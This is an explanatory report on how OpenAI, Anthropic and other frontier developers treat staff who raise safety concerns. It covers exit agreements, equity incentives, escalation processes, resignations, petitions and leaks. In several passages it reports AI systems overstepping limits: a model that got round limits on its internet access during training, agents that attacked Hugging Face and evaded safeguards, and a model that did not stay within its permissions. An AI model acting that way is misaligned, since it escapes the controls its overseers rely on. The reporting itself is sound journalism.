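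One employee refused and sought legal advice. OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him he could not take part in future tender offers. He would still have owned his shares, but with no public listing expected, he might have been unable to sell them for years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, also refused to sign. He had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company. Because he had not signed, he could talk about an agreement that others had to keep secret. His refusal shows that the threat of losing equity does not silence everyone, but the threat was still strong enough that most of his colleagues gave in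 to it.

Altman apologised the day after Vox's first report. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then obtained the incorporation documents of the company that held the staff's equity, which Altman had signed in April 2023. The documents gave OpenAI the power to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and to choose who could sell in a tender. Jason Kwon, the strategy chief, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier, but he had signed the letter with the 60-day demand. Executives do sign papers they haven't read closely, so the signatures don't prove that either man lied, but they make ignorance a poor excuse.

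Within a week of the first report, OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from them, except where the agreement bound both sides. In a memo quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, the company told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was releasing most of its former employees from the terms. But *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, pointed out that few people had publicly confirmed their release. It proposed that former staff who were free to criticise the company say so in public, so that readers could draw conclusions about those who did not.

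These promises left open who could sell shares. In June 2024 OpenAI gave current and former staff the same sales limit and again allowed people who had joined competitors to sell, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). It also said it would not use its power to buy back a former employee's shares at "fair market value". That power had worried former staff because they had told the tax authorities their units were worth $0 when they received them. Current staff still get priority when a tender attracts more sellers than the buyers can accommodate.

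In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to waive their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. If true, this would have been more serious than a ban on public criticism, because federal rules restrict such terms and because they would have discouraged confidential reports to people with the power to investigate. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

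### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. In mid-2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on a public forum that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June. He also said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to disclose that they had, and he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on this point.

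A commenter replied to McCandlish that the agreements he had seen were perfectly clear and forbade any mention of the non-disparagement terms. In a follow-up (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*), McCandlish did not deny that Anthropic had offered such confidential agreements. He said that people were now free to mention them, whatever they had signed, but that Anthropic would honour its existing obligations, such as those in mutual agreements.

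Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, signed an agreement in 2022, after six months at Anthropic, that barred him from criticising the company or disclosing the agreement. He received a cash payment for signing. He had no equity to lose, so he could have refused and kept everything he had earned. Nanda wrote in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered refusing. Anthropic released him from the agreement when he asked. It had treated him better than OpenAI treated its departing staff, because it offered him new money instead of threatening to take what he already had. The two companies' agreements still had much the same effect on the public, who could learn neither what the criticism was nor why it was missing.

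### The terms in 2025 and 2026

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have made its current exit agreement public. Outsiders know the 2024 terms mainly through leaks and admissions, and they have only the companies' promises that those terms are gone. Share sales since then are consistent with the promises. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI loosened its rules for a tender offer late that year, and former staff could take part in Anthropic's buyback in 2025. But taking part in a sale does not show what a person signed on leaving. In a June 2025 press release, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), Senator Chris Coons's office still complained that AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements discouraged reports to the government, though it did not name a company or quote a contract.

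AI companies can also restrict what current staff publish. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, described his terms in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He needs the company's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there. He can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications team informally updated about his plans. He settled these terms before starting and was already a well-known writer, so a junior engineer may not have the same freedom.

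Former employees released from non-disparagement terms are still bound by confidentiality. A former employee may be free to call the company reckless, but she can't publish the test result that convinced her. Readers may then dismiss her as disgruntled, and the company can reply that it knows things she can't discuss.

### A rule for deciding whether to speak

A simple rule shows how these arrangements affect an employee's choice. She speaks if

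*p × V > q × L + C*

where *p* is the chance that speaking makes a difference, *V* is what that difference is worth to her, *q* is the chance of retaliation, *L* is what she would then lose, and *C* is the legal and career cost she bears in any case. *V* need not be selfish. It can be the amount she would give up to have the company fix a dangerous fault.

In this invented example, two employees know about the same fault and would each lose $300,000 in pay if the company dismissed them. One also has $3.7 million in unvested equity, while the other has sold her shares and has nothing left to vest.

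| | Large unvested equity | Already sold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of making a difference (*p*) | 10% | 10% |
| Value of the difference to her (*V*) | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| **Expected benefit** | **$200,000** | **$200,000** |
| Chance of retaliation (*q*) | 10% | 10% |
| Loss from retaliation (*L*) | $4,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Legal and career costs (*C*) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| **Expected cost** | **$450,000** | **$80,000** |
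| Decision | Stays silent | Speaks |

The first employee stays silent even though she thinks retaliation is unlikely and cares about the fault as much as her colleague does. She would speak only if she thought the chance of retaliation was below 3.75 per cent. An enforceable ban on retaliation could lower her estimate that far, but only if she trusted the ban.

Faster vesting would reduce *L*, the employee's possible loss, as would a rule that dismissed staff keep some of their unvested shares. At a 10 per cent chance of retaliation, *L* would have to fall below $1.5 million for her to speak out. Free legal advice and a release from non-disparagement terms would reduce *C*, but she would stay silent even if *C* were zero, because the expected loss of $400,000 would still be twice the benefit. A regulator with a duty to investigate would raise *p*, which would have to exceed 22.5 per cent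 for her to speak out.

A person who has left a company can no longer lose unvested shares by criticizing it, so she should be freer to speak than when she worked there. But under its old exit papers, OpenAI could threaten $4 million of her vested equity, which would again give her a large financial reason to stay silent.

Employees who have sold their equity may still not speak out. If the second employee thought speaking had only a 1 per cent chance of achieving anything, the expected benefit would fall to $20,000 and she would keep quiet too. Several people may also know about the same fault, and each may wait for another to take the risk.

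The rule probably understates the pressure on the first employee. If the $4 million is most of what she owns, she may fear a one-in-ten chance of losing it far more than losing $400,000 for certain. Few people can estimate these numbers or do the calculation.

### Motivated reasoning, loyalty and the fear of exclusion

Equity can also change what an employee believes. Through motivated reasoning, she may come to think that the fault is minor or that her managers are dealing with it, because those beliefs let her keep both her money and her good opinion of herself. In the rule, *V* shrinks before she has considered speaking. If surveyed, she would truthfully say that nothing had stopped her from raising a concern.

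Carlsmith chose to accept Anthropic equity for the time being, although he thinks that technology like Anthropic's has at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He admits that shareholders could lose a great deal if the company did something as drastic as dropping out of the race to build more powerful models, and that this could bias their judgement. Even a shareholder with sound judgement could be tempted, since the best decision for them may not be the best one for the world. He weighs this against what he could donate, as well as financial security, helping his family and the freedom to choose his next job. He plans to live so that he could comfortably leave the company or see the shares lose their value, and says he may give them up later.

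A reader of the post objected that someone who helps evaluate an AI system should not stand to lose huge sums if the evaluation goes badly. Carlsmith replied that refusing equity would remove much of the conflict of interest, though a cash salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble. He was unsure what the general policy should be. A company could replace equity with cash for its safety staff alone and match the total pay of other staff. If safety staff gave up their equity without replacement, their jobs would pay much less, and good researchers who also care about money might choose to work on making models more powerful instead.

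Another Anthropic employee wrote in the same discussion that he could not recall ever thinking about his equity when arguing internally for something commercially costly. A commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed but said that friends, status and the wish to belong distorted his views far more than his shares did. Neither could prove the point, because introspection is poor evidence about unconscious bias. Carlsmith's frankness is good evidence that Anthropic will hire someone who publicly calls its work extremely dangerous, but weaker evidence about whether an employee could safely criticise a particular decision by her own manager.

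Loyalty to colleagues can keep employees quiet even when they own no shares. A public accusation may embarrass friends on the accused team or help a competitor that the employee thinks is worse. The public criticism that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic suggests these pressures are strong.

Visa status can make dismissal far more serious. An H-1B visa ties a foreign engineer in the United States to a sponsoring employer. If she loses her job, she generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. Her family's right to stay may depend on hers. Selling her shares would pay for a lawyer but would not remove this risk. No study seems to have measured how much this risk affects criticism of AI companies.

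There are also only a few frontier developers, and their staff know one another. An employee who expects other companies to regard her as a leaker may fear for her career as well as her job. This fear is probably weakest among leading technical researchers. Meta hired more than 20 people from OpenAI in 2025 and offered some recruits hundreds of millions of dollars. A company willing to offer that much may overlook a critical essay. Policy and safety researchers have fewer potential employers and are the most likely to know about a safety problem.

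### Whether wealth silences people or frees them

Shares can also make criticism easier once staff have sold them, because an employee with several million dollars can afford to lose her job. Many employees are now in that position. In *AI liquidity*, Wilson (2026) put the total cashed out by OpenAI and Anthropic staff at $14 billion.

But the chance to sell shares reduces employees' financial stake in the company only if they take it. Early in 2026, Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find Anthropic employees willing to sell, apparently because many thought the company was worth more than its valuation. Even an employee who sells all her vested shares may have years of unvested shares still to come.

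Another defence of equity is that it gives staff a reason to protect the company's long-term reputation. A disaster could wipe out the value of their shares, so they should want to find faults early. This is a good reason to expect staff to object inside the company, where fixing a fault costs shareholders little, but a weaker reason to expect public criticism, which could lower the share price at once. Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth, however much the company harms other people, so equity gives them too little reason to worry about the worst outcomes.

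Equity may make an internal warning more persuasive. One commenter on Carlsmith's post imagined an employee telling colleagues that a safety measure would cost her money too. The commenter thought outsiders would react differently, because many already suspect that AI companies' staff talk about extinction to promote the product.

Researchers could use Anthropic's 2025 buyback to test whether wealth makes staff more willing to criticise their employer. Only staff with at least two years' service could sell shares, up to a fifth of their holding and no more than $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Those who had just reached two years were probably much like those who had just missed it, apart from being able to sell. If they later became more willing than the other group to criticise the company, the money would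 be the likely reason. Because public criticism is so rare, researchers would have to survey both groups anonymously about what they would be prepared to say. The dates in Anthropic's lock-up allow similar comparisons, because the prospectus fixed them in advance.

In May 2024, OpenAI released its former staff from non-disparagement agreements, and within weeks some of them signed the letter asking for a right to warn the public. This was almost a clean test of the agreements' effect, except that the scandal that forced the release had also given former staff a new reason to be angry, so it is unclear from the timing whether the release or the anger led them to sign.

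Testing the argument about reputation would require the companies' own records. If equity makes staff protective of the company's future, those with the most shares should report more safety problems internally than colleagues who do similar work but own fewer. If they report fewer problems, fear or motivated reasoning would be the better explanation. A company could let an outside researcher match anonymised reports to shareholdings without revealing what any report was about.

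## How safety disagreements travel inside companies, and whether they change decisions

Employees who never criticise their company in public may still do so at work. Their influence depends on who hears them and whether that person can delay a release.

### From a colleague to the board

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI finds that an unreleased model sometimes writes a false account of its reasoning. She will probably show a colleague first. He can check her result but can't delay the release, and she may drop the matter if he thinks the behaviour is harmless. Her manager can give her time to investigate. If the release requires a test that their team runs, he can also refuse to sign off. But he has deadlines, so he may postpone the investigation until after the launch even if he agrees with her. She could post the result on an internal forum where executives might see it, but nobody there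 has to reply.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff reviews a new model's test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The group can't block a release. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the decision and can accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and since September 2024 it has had the authority to delay a release until the company deals with its concerns.

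An objection can stall even if everyone follows this process. The advisory group may never learn of the researcher's result if nobody includes it in the reports the group reads. The 2025 framework set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but none for false reasoning, so even if the group took her finding seriously, no rule would require a delay. Directors work part-time and know mostly what executives tell them. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

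Until Anthropic rewrote its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and informed the board. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. From late 2024 the officer was Jared Kaplan, also a co-founder, like the chief executive, so both decision-makers had large shareholdings in the company.

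The power to delay a release is little use against a model that the company never plans to release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed such a model, called Model 2. Its staff were using it and another model "heavily" for coding, AI agent tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Internal use can begin gradually, without a launch date that forces anyone to decide whether it is safe.

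A company has robust debate about safety if people can object, decision-makers hear them, objections sometimes change decisions, and objectors keep their standing afterwards. Objections need to succeed only sometimes, because many will be mistaken. An employee who keeps her job has still lost standing if her manager gives her duller projects or her colleagues stop inviting her to meetings.

### The OpenAI board crisis of 2023

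In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been candid with it. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an Atlantic article that drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to the article, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told three other directors that Altman was not the person who should have "the finger on the button for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The board had also found that Altman had not been open about several matters, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases. A senior scientist's objection had therefore reached the board, which acted on it.

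More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Nearly everyone signed the letter, but they had reasons to do so besides any preference for Altman's approach to safety over the board's. The directors had barely explained why they dismissed Altman, the crisis threatened a planned sale of staff shares, and an employee who refused to sign would have stood out. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI later concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis is therefore little guide to how OpenAI handles a specific safety objection. It is better evidence that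 a board's legal powers are not enough if the staff can threaten to leave together.

### The departures of 2024 and the Right to Warn letter

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's superalignment team, left the company in May 2024. The team studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's reason for leaving. Leike also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get computing power. As the team's co-leader, he could raise his objections with those leaders directly, so by his own account they heard them but mostly did not act on them.

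OpenAI then split up the team and moved its members to other teams, according to *Openness on OpenAI* by Aaronson, who was one of them. That August Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He described those who had left as "individually giving up" and did not think they had co-ordinated. Kokotajlo was already a critic of the company, and his estimate leaves out staff who worked on other kinds of safety. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, resigned after six years, and the company disbanded his team. A colleague of his left soon afterwards and told staff that, with the team gone, she thought she could do more from outside.

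These former employees are a self-selected group, since they chose both to leave and to explain why. People who left because they had lost interest, or who thought OpenAI was too cautious, had less reason to say so in public.

In June 2024 thirteen people, eleven of them current or former OpenAI staff and two from Google DeepMind, published the letter known as *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to do four things:

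- make no agreements that forbid criticism of the companies' risks, and never punish such criticism by withholding vested equity;
- create an anonymous way for current and former staff to report risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation;
- support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

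The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide whether the other routes had failed, and the company could not take back information she published by mistake.

Kokotajlo helped organise the letter, and nobody tried to make the signers representative. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*, 2024, reprinted from the New York Times). Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind then and still does, signed with his own name. OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial". The anonymous signatures are good evidence that some OpenAI staff did not expect to keep their standing if they objected openly, but not that they were right to expect this.

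### Who signed *Pacing the Frontier*

Signing *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 petition, carried much less risk because many bosses had signed it too. The petition later reached 1,386 signatures. In a post quoted by thezvi, Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that this was about 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier developers.

Her guess looks too high. Andrew Trask counted the signatures from three companies on the day of publication and compared them with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. thezvi reproduced his figures:

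| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| **Total** | **26,259** | **1,095** | **4.2%** |

Even if all 1,386 eventual signers had worked at these three companies, they would have made up only 5.3 per cent of the staff. LinkedIn is a rough guide to staff numbers, but its figure for Anthropic is close to the roughly 5,300 people the company employed in September. Wang may have been thinking of a narrower group, such as technical staff.

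The signers were self-selected, though the organisers seem to have tried harder to recruit senior people. Anthropic's share may be higher because its staff are more worried than OpenAI's, or because signing felt more natural at a company whose chief executive and several co-founders had already signed.

### Resignations, testimony and interviews in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He moved to Anthropic in May 2026, reportedly because he thought it was more open about safety. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he took his concerns to his bosses and considered moving to a safety job, but resigned in September because even safety work at Anthropic "felt like being complicit in the race". His managers heard him, but he wanted the industry to slow down, and none of the managers immediately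 above him could have agreed to that. He had also been at Anthropic for only about four months, so his case is limited evidence about how the company deals with objections.

On 5 October Coxon told the New York City Council that humanity would more likely than not lose control to AI. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that Julie Menin, the council's speaker, had asked him to testify while she was promoting bills to regulate the industry. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified by video. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. The former employees who testified were well-known critics rather than a cross-section of people who had left.

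Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI did not know how likely a catastrophe was, but thought that even a 1 per cent chance was not "remotely acceptable". Coxon would agree, but they differ over whether OpenAI is acting as if it believed this.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that says it largely agrees with Coxon, recorded video interviews with 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for the website frominside.ai. It had published 12 of them when Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the series. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent. Nanda put it at 10 per cent or more, which he called absurdly high. When the subject of marketing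 came up, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

Palisade acknowledges that it recruited interviewees through its own contacts, that most who agreed had something they wanted to say, and that safety staff are over-represented. The only interviewee from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, had already left the company. The series is still useful because current employees gave their names and their reasons, which most newspaper sources do not.

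David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI at the start of October, had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, which thezvi quotes at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that OpenAI's problem was its culture more than any particular rule. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague in his three and a half years there who had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

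OpenAI's approach had been to release models, learn from what went wrong and fix it. Robinson told NPR that this worked well for chatbots but that AI agents require much more rigour (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). His essay illustrated the weakness with a model that got round limits on its internet access during training. The monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*. OpenAI responded that it keeps tightening its safety procedures and does not hesitate to pause training or delay launches when necessary, according to Ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר*.

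If Robinson is right about OpenAI's lack of outside expertise, robust debate would not be enough to make its models safe. Even if an objection reached all the right people, they could still choose a poor remedy because none of them had run a system in which a single mistake can kill people.

### The Axios report of November 2026

Mills's 24 November report in Axios suggests that staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic disagree among themselves as well as with their managers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says some think researchers can fix the problems with the most powerful internal models, while others want the companies to stop training new ones. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reports that several employees feared executives would put profit before safety and had lost touch with how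 serious the risks were. If they are right, decision-makers are not really hearing the objections. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios report did not name these employees or give the executives' answer to that accusation.

Axios had more than two dozen sources "familiar" with the debates, but it is unclear how many worked at each company and in what jobs. Two dozen well-placed people can establish that there is a serious dispute, but not how many of the two companies' roughly 16,000 employees are on each side. Anthropic's shares had been trading for about a week, and any sources who held them were at least speaking against their own financial interest.

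Some executives have criticised the AI race in writing, which is hard to square with the accusation that they are out of touch. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the idea of racing ahead regardless of the consequences "absurd" in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But he and other leaders were mostly asking governments and rivals to help slow the whole industry, while many of the staff who want a halt think their own company should stop even if others don't. Irving told Reuters that companies could stop on their own, and that they exaggerate how much stopping depends on co-ordination.

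Executives may believe their staff's warnings and still refuse to stop development, because a company that stopped alone might lose its customers and best researchers to a less careful rival, and the dangerous model would still appear. This argument's weakness is that every frontier developer can use it at once. After Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless continued to train increasingly powerful models.

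### Staff who criticise their company and stay

Some staff have criticised their employers publicly and kept their jobs. Joshua Achiam, who had objected to OpenAI's subpoenas, still worked there nine months later and signed *Pacing the Frontier*. When Robinson resigned, Achiam publicly called the core of his criticism "substantial and correct". Another OpenAI employee, who writes as roon, defended the company's past practice of learning from releases, but accepted that continuing it much further might now be too dangerous. Public disagreement like this, under real names or well-known pseudonyms, would be unusual at most large companies.

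Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned models at OpenAI, wrote when he signed the July petition that the world might soon want an "indefinite ban on AI development". This went much further than the petition or anything OpenAI had endorsed. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026, though the company and the researchers disagree about why.

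A few months earlier, in February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies not to let the US military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* explains that Anthropic had already rejected the military's demands for these uses. Unlike *Pacing the Frontier*, this letter asked the signers' own employers to turn down a customer. It is strong evidence that staff could object. But both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had refused, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, so it is weak evidence that staff could change decisions.

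OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. This made it safer for staff to talk about slowing down, but it required little of the companies, because the petition does not call for any company to slow down now. OpenAI has made a more substantial concession by putting Paul Christiano, a researcher who has warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, on its board. If a worried employee's objection reaches the board, she now has at least one likely ally there.

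### What caused the pauses of 2026

A company gives up much more by pausing or delaying a model than by endorsing a petition, so pauses and delays would be the best evidence of successful objections if objections had caused them. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model and paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused training and other work with its most capable models, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, that model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

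The timing suggests that incidents were the immediate cause. The August decisions came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the September pause came days after a model in training got round the limits on its internet access. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face attack had started a broader change in thinking inside the companies about how to build more powerful models safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

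OpenAI said it slowed Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in its Preparedness Framework. Staff had written that threshold years before Astra existed. Writing thresholds in advance may be the most effective way for employees to influence a release, because a colleague who invokes an agreed threshold does not have to persuade the chief executive from scratch just before a launch. The people rewriting the framework may therefore affect future releases more than anyone who objects to a particular release.

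Objections from staff probably mattered too, but it is hard to tell how much. Andrew Curran, a commentator quoted by IBTimes UK, had the impression that people he knew at the companies began to change their attitudes in June, before the Hugging Face attack, as they saw what internal models could do. Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace shortly after Coxon resigned and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, publicly voiced his fears. Coxon and Hubinger may have affected its timing, but Amodei had signed the July petition before either of them spoke out, so they can hardly have given him the idea.

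The companies faced political pressure both to slow down and to keep going. Wright reports that calls for a pause grew in Congress after the Hugging Face attack, while President Trump dismissed such calls as a "HOAX" that would help China.

The incidents most likely made it harder for executives to dismiss objections that staff were already raising. A costly decision made after an objection, without any incident, would be clearer evidence that objections work. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security, but the company has not said who asked for the delay. Its decision not to release Model 2 doesn't count, because Anthropic told Axios that it had never intended to release the model.

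Companies could use their own records to show, in part, whether safety disagreements change decisions. OpenAI, for example, could publish how often its Safety Advisory Group recommended a delay or stronger safeguards, and how often the chief executive agreed. Competitors and attackers would learn nothing useful from these figures. If the group had never recommended a delay, or the chief executive had always overruled it, outsiders would learn a good deal about whether the process is more than a formality.

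### Leaving or staying

Nanda told Palisade that he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work there directly reduced the risks. Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Robinson felt he should have stayed at OpenAI to fight for a different way of thinking, but that the speed of work there made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

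Whether it is better to resign or stay depends partly on the job. A member of the Safety Advisory Group who resigns gives up a chance to comment on every major release, and the chief executive may choose a more agreeable replacement. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so by leaving he stopped contributing to the work he objected to. One engineer's absence hardly slows a company with thousands of staff, but it would be odd to advise someone to keep building more powerful models to have a say in making them safe.

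Resigning also attracts attention that an internal memo does not. The exits of Sutskever and Leike in 2024 prompted other former OpenAI staff to speak, and Coxon's exit two years later prompted serving staff to speak. But the effect may weaken with repetition. Robinson began his essay by admitting that such resignations had become "something of a cliché".

Resignations over safety can weaken a company's internal debate more than the number of departures suggests. In a hypothetical department of 40 people, 16 would object to a risky release. If the company picks five of the 40 at random to review it, there is a 6 per cent chance that none of the five would object. That chance rises to 21 per cent if eight of the 16 resign, and to 31 per cent if the company replaces those eight with people who would not object.

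People who leave often join another developer, so their departure can move the debate to another company as well as weaken it. Anthropic's seven founders came from OpenAI, and Leike joined Anthropic after resigning from OpenAI. This may partly explain why Anthropic's staff signed the July petition at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. Such moves benefit the world if the more cautious company leads the industry, but they leave the less cautious company with fewer people to restrain it.

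Staff can also stay and work less hard. After the October dismissals, Pamela Mishkin, the former OpenAI employee who had talked about staying as a way to use leverage, told people at AI companies that it was "a great time to pace" and suggested a long lunch. She was at least half joking. Quietly withholding effort might slow a project slightly, but managers would not learn from it what is wrong with the project.

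Some people who stay at AI companies may have no objection to suppress. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed many people in the industry off the record, told Qureshi about one who considered a future of superintelligent AIs more worth preserving than one run by humans. Sun does not think this view is common, but someone who holds it has no wish to slow down and would keep quiet without any threat or contract.

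### The missing survey

No published anonymous survey appears to be representative of frontier developers' staff. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, has surveyed employees of these companies, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, but its respondents are likely to have unusual experiences or opinions. In December 2024, a much bigger survey by AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was 18 per cent and the median 10 per cent. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, or 1,489 people. The survey also covered the wider field, not just frontier developers, and answers about extinction don't show whether managers listen to their staff's concerns.

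Outsiders can't draw a random sample of a company's staff because only the company has a full staff list. A company could give its list to a university, which would choose names at random, run the survey and keep individual answers from the company. The university could ask staff whether they had objected to a safety decision in the past year, whether anyone with the power to change it had replied, whether the decision had changed, and whether their work or pay had suffered. If most of the people chosen replied, 400 answers would give results accurate to within about five percentage points.

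## Leaks, investigations and dismissals

Employees who cannot change a decision from inside a company sometimes give confidential information to reporters or outside researchers. The company may then investigate its staff, and anyone who has talked to outsiders can come under suspicion, even if they leaked nothing.

### What leaks reveal and what they cost

Leaks have revealed information that official requests did not. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI about its models' cybersecurity incidents and asked for the logs. Casar (2026) complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not released them. The New York Times later reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the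 tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), lawmakers complained that OpenAI's reply to Casar had not mentioned these warnings.

Press reports can also lead to official questions. Senator Richard Blumenthal demanded records from OpenAI after the Times published new details of how its agents had evaded their safeguards, according to his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026). In 2024, leaked exit papers led OpenAI to drop its threats against departing staff's vested equity within about a week.

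The most obvious harm from a leak is that competitors can copy what it exposes. Leaks also complicate security, because a company that has just lost a secret may not know at first whether a worried employee, a competitor or a spy took it. Spying is a realistic possibility, since the authorities arrested a Saudi national in 2026 for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

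Fear of leaks can lead companies to show less to legitimate outsiders. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Anthropic kept model architectures out of its access agreement with METR because it thought those details had a high risk of leaking.

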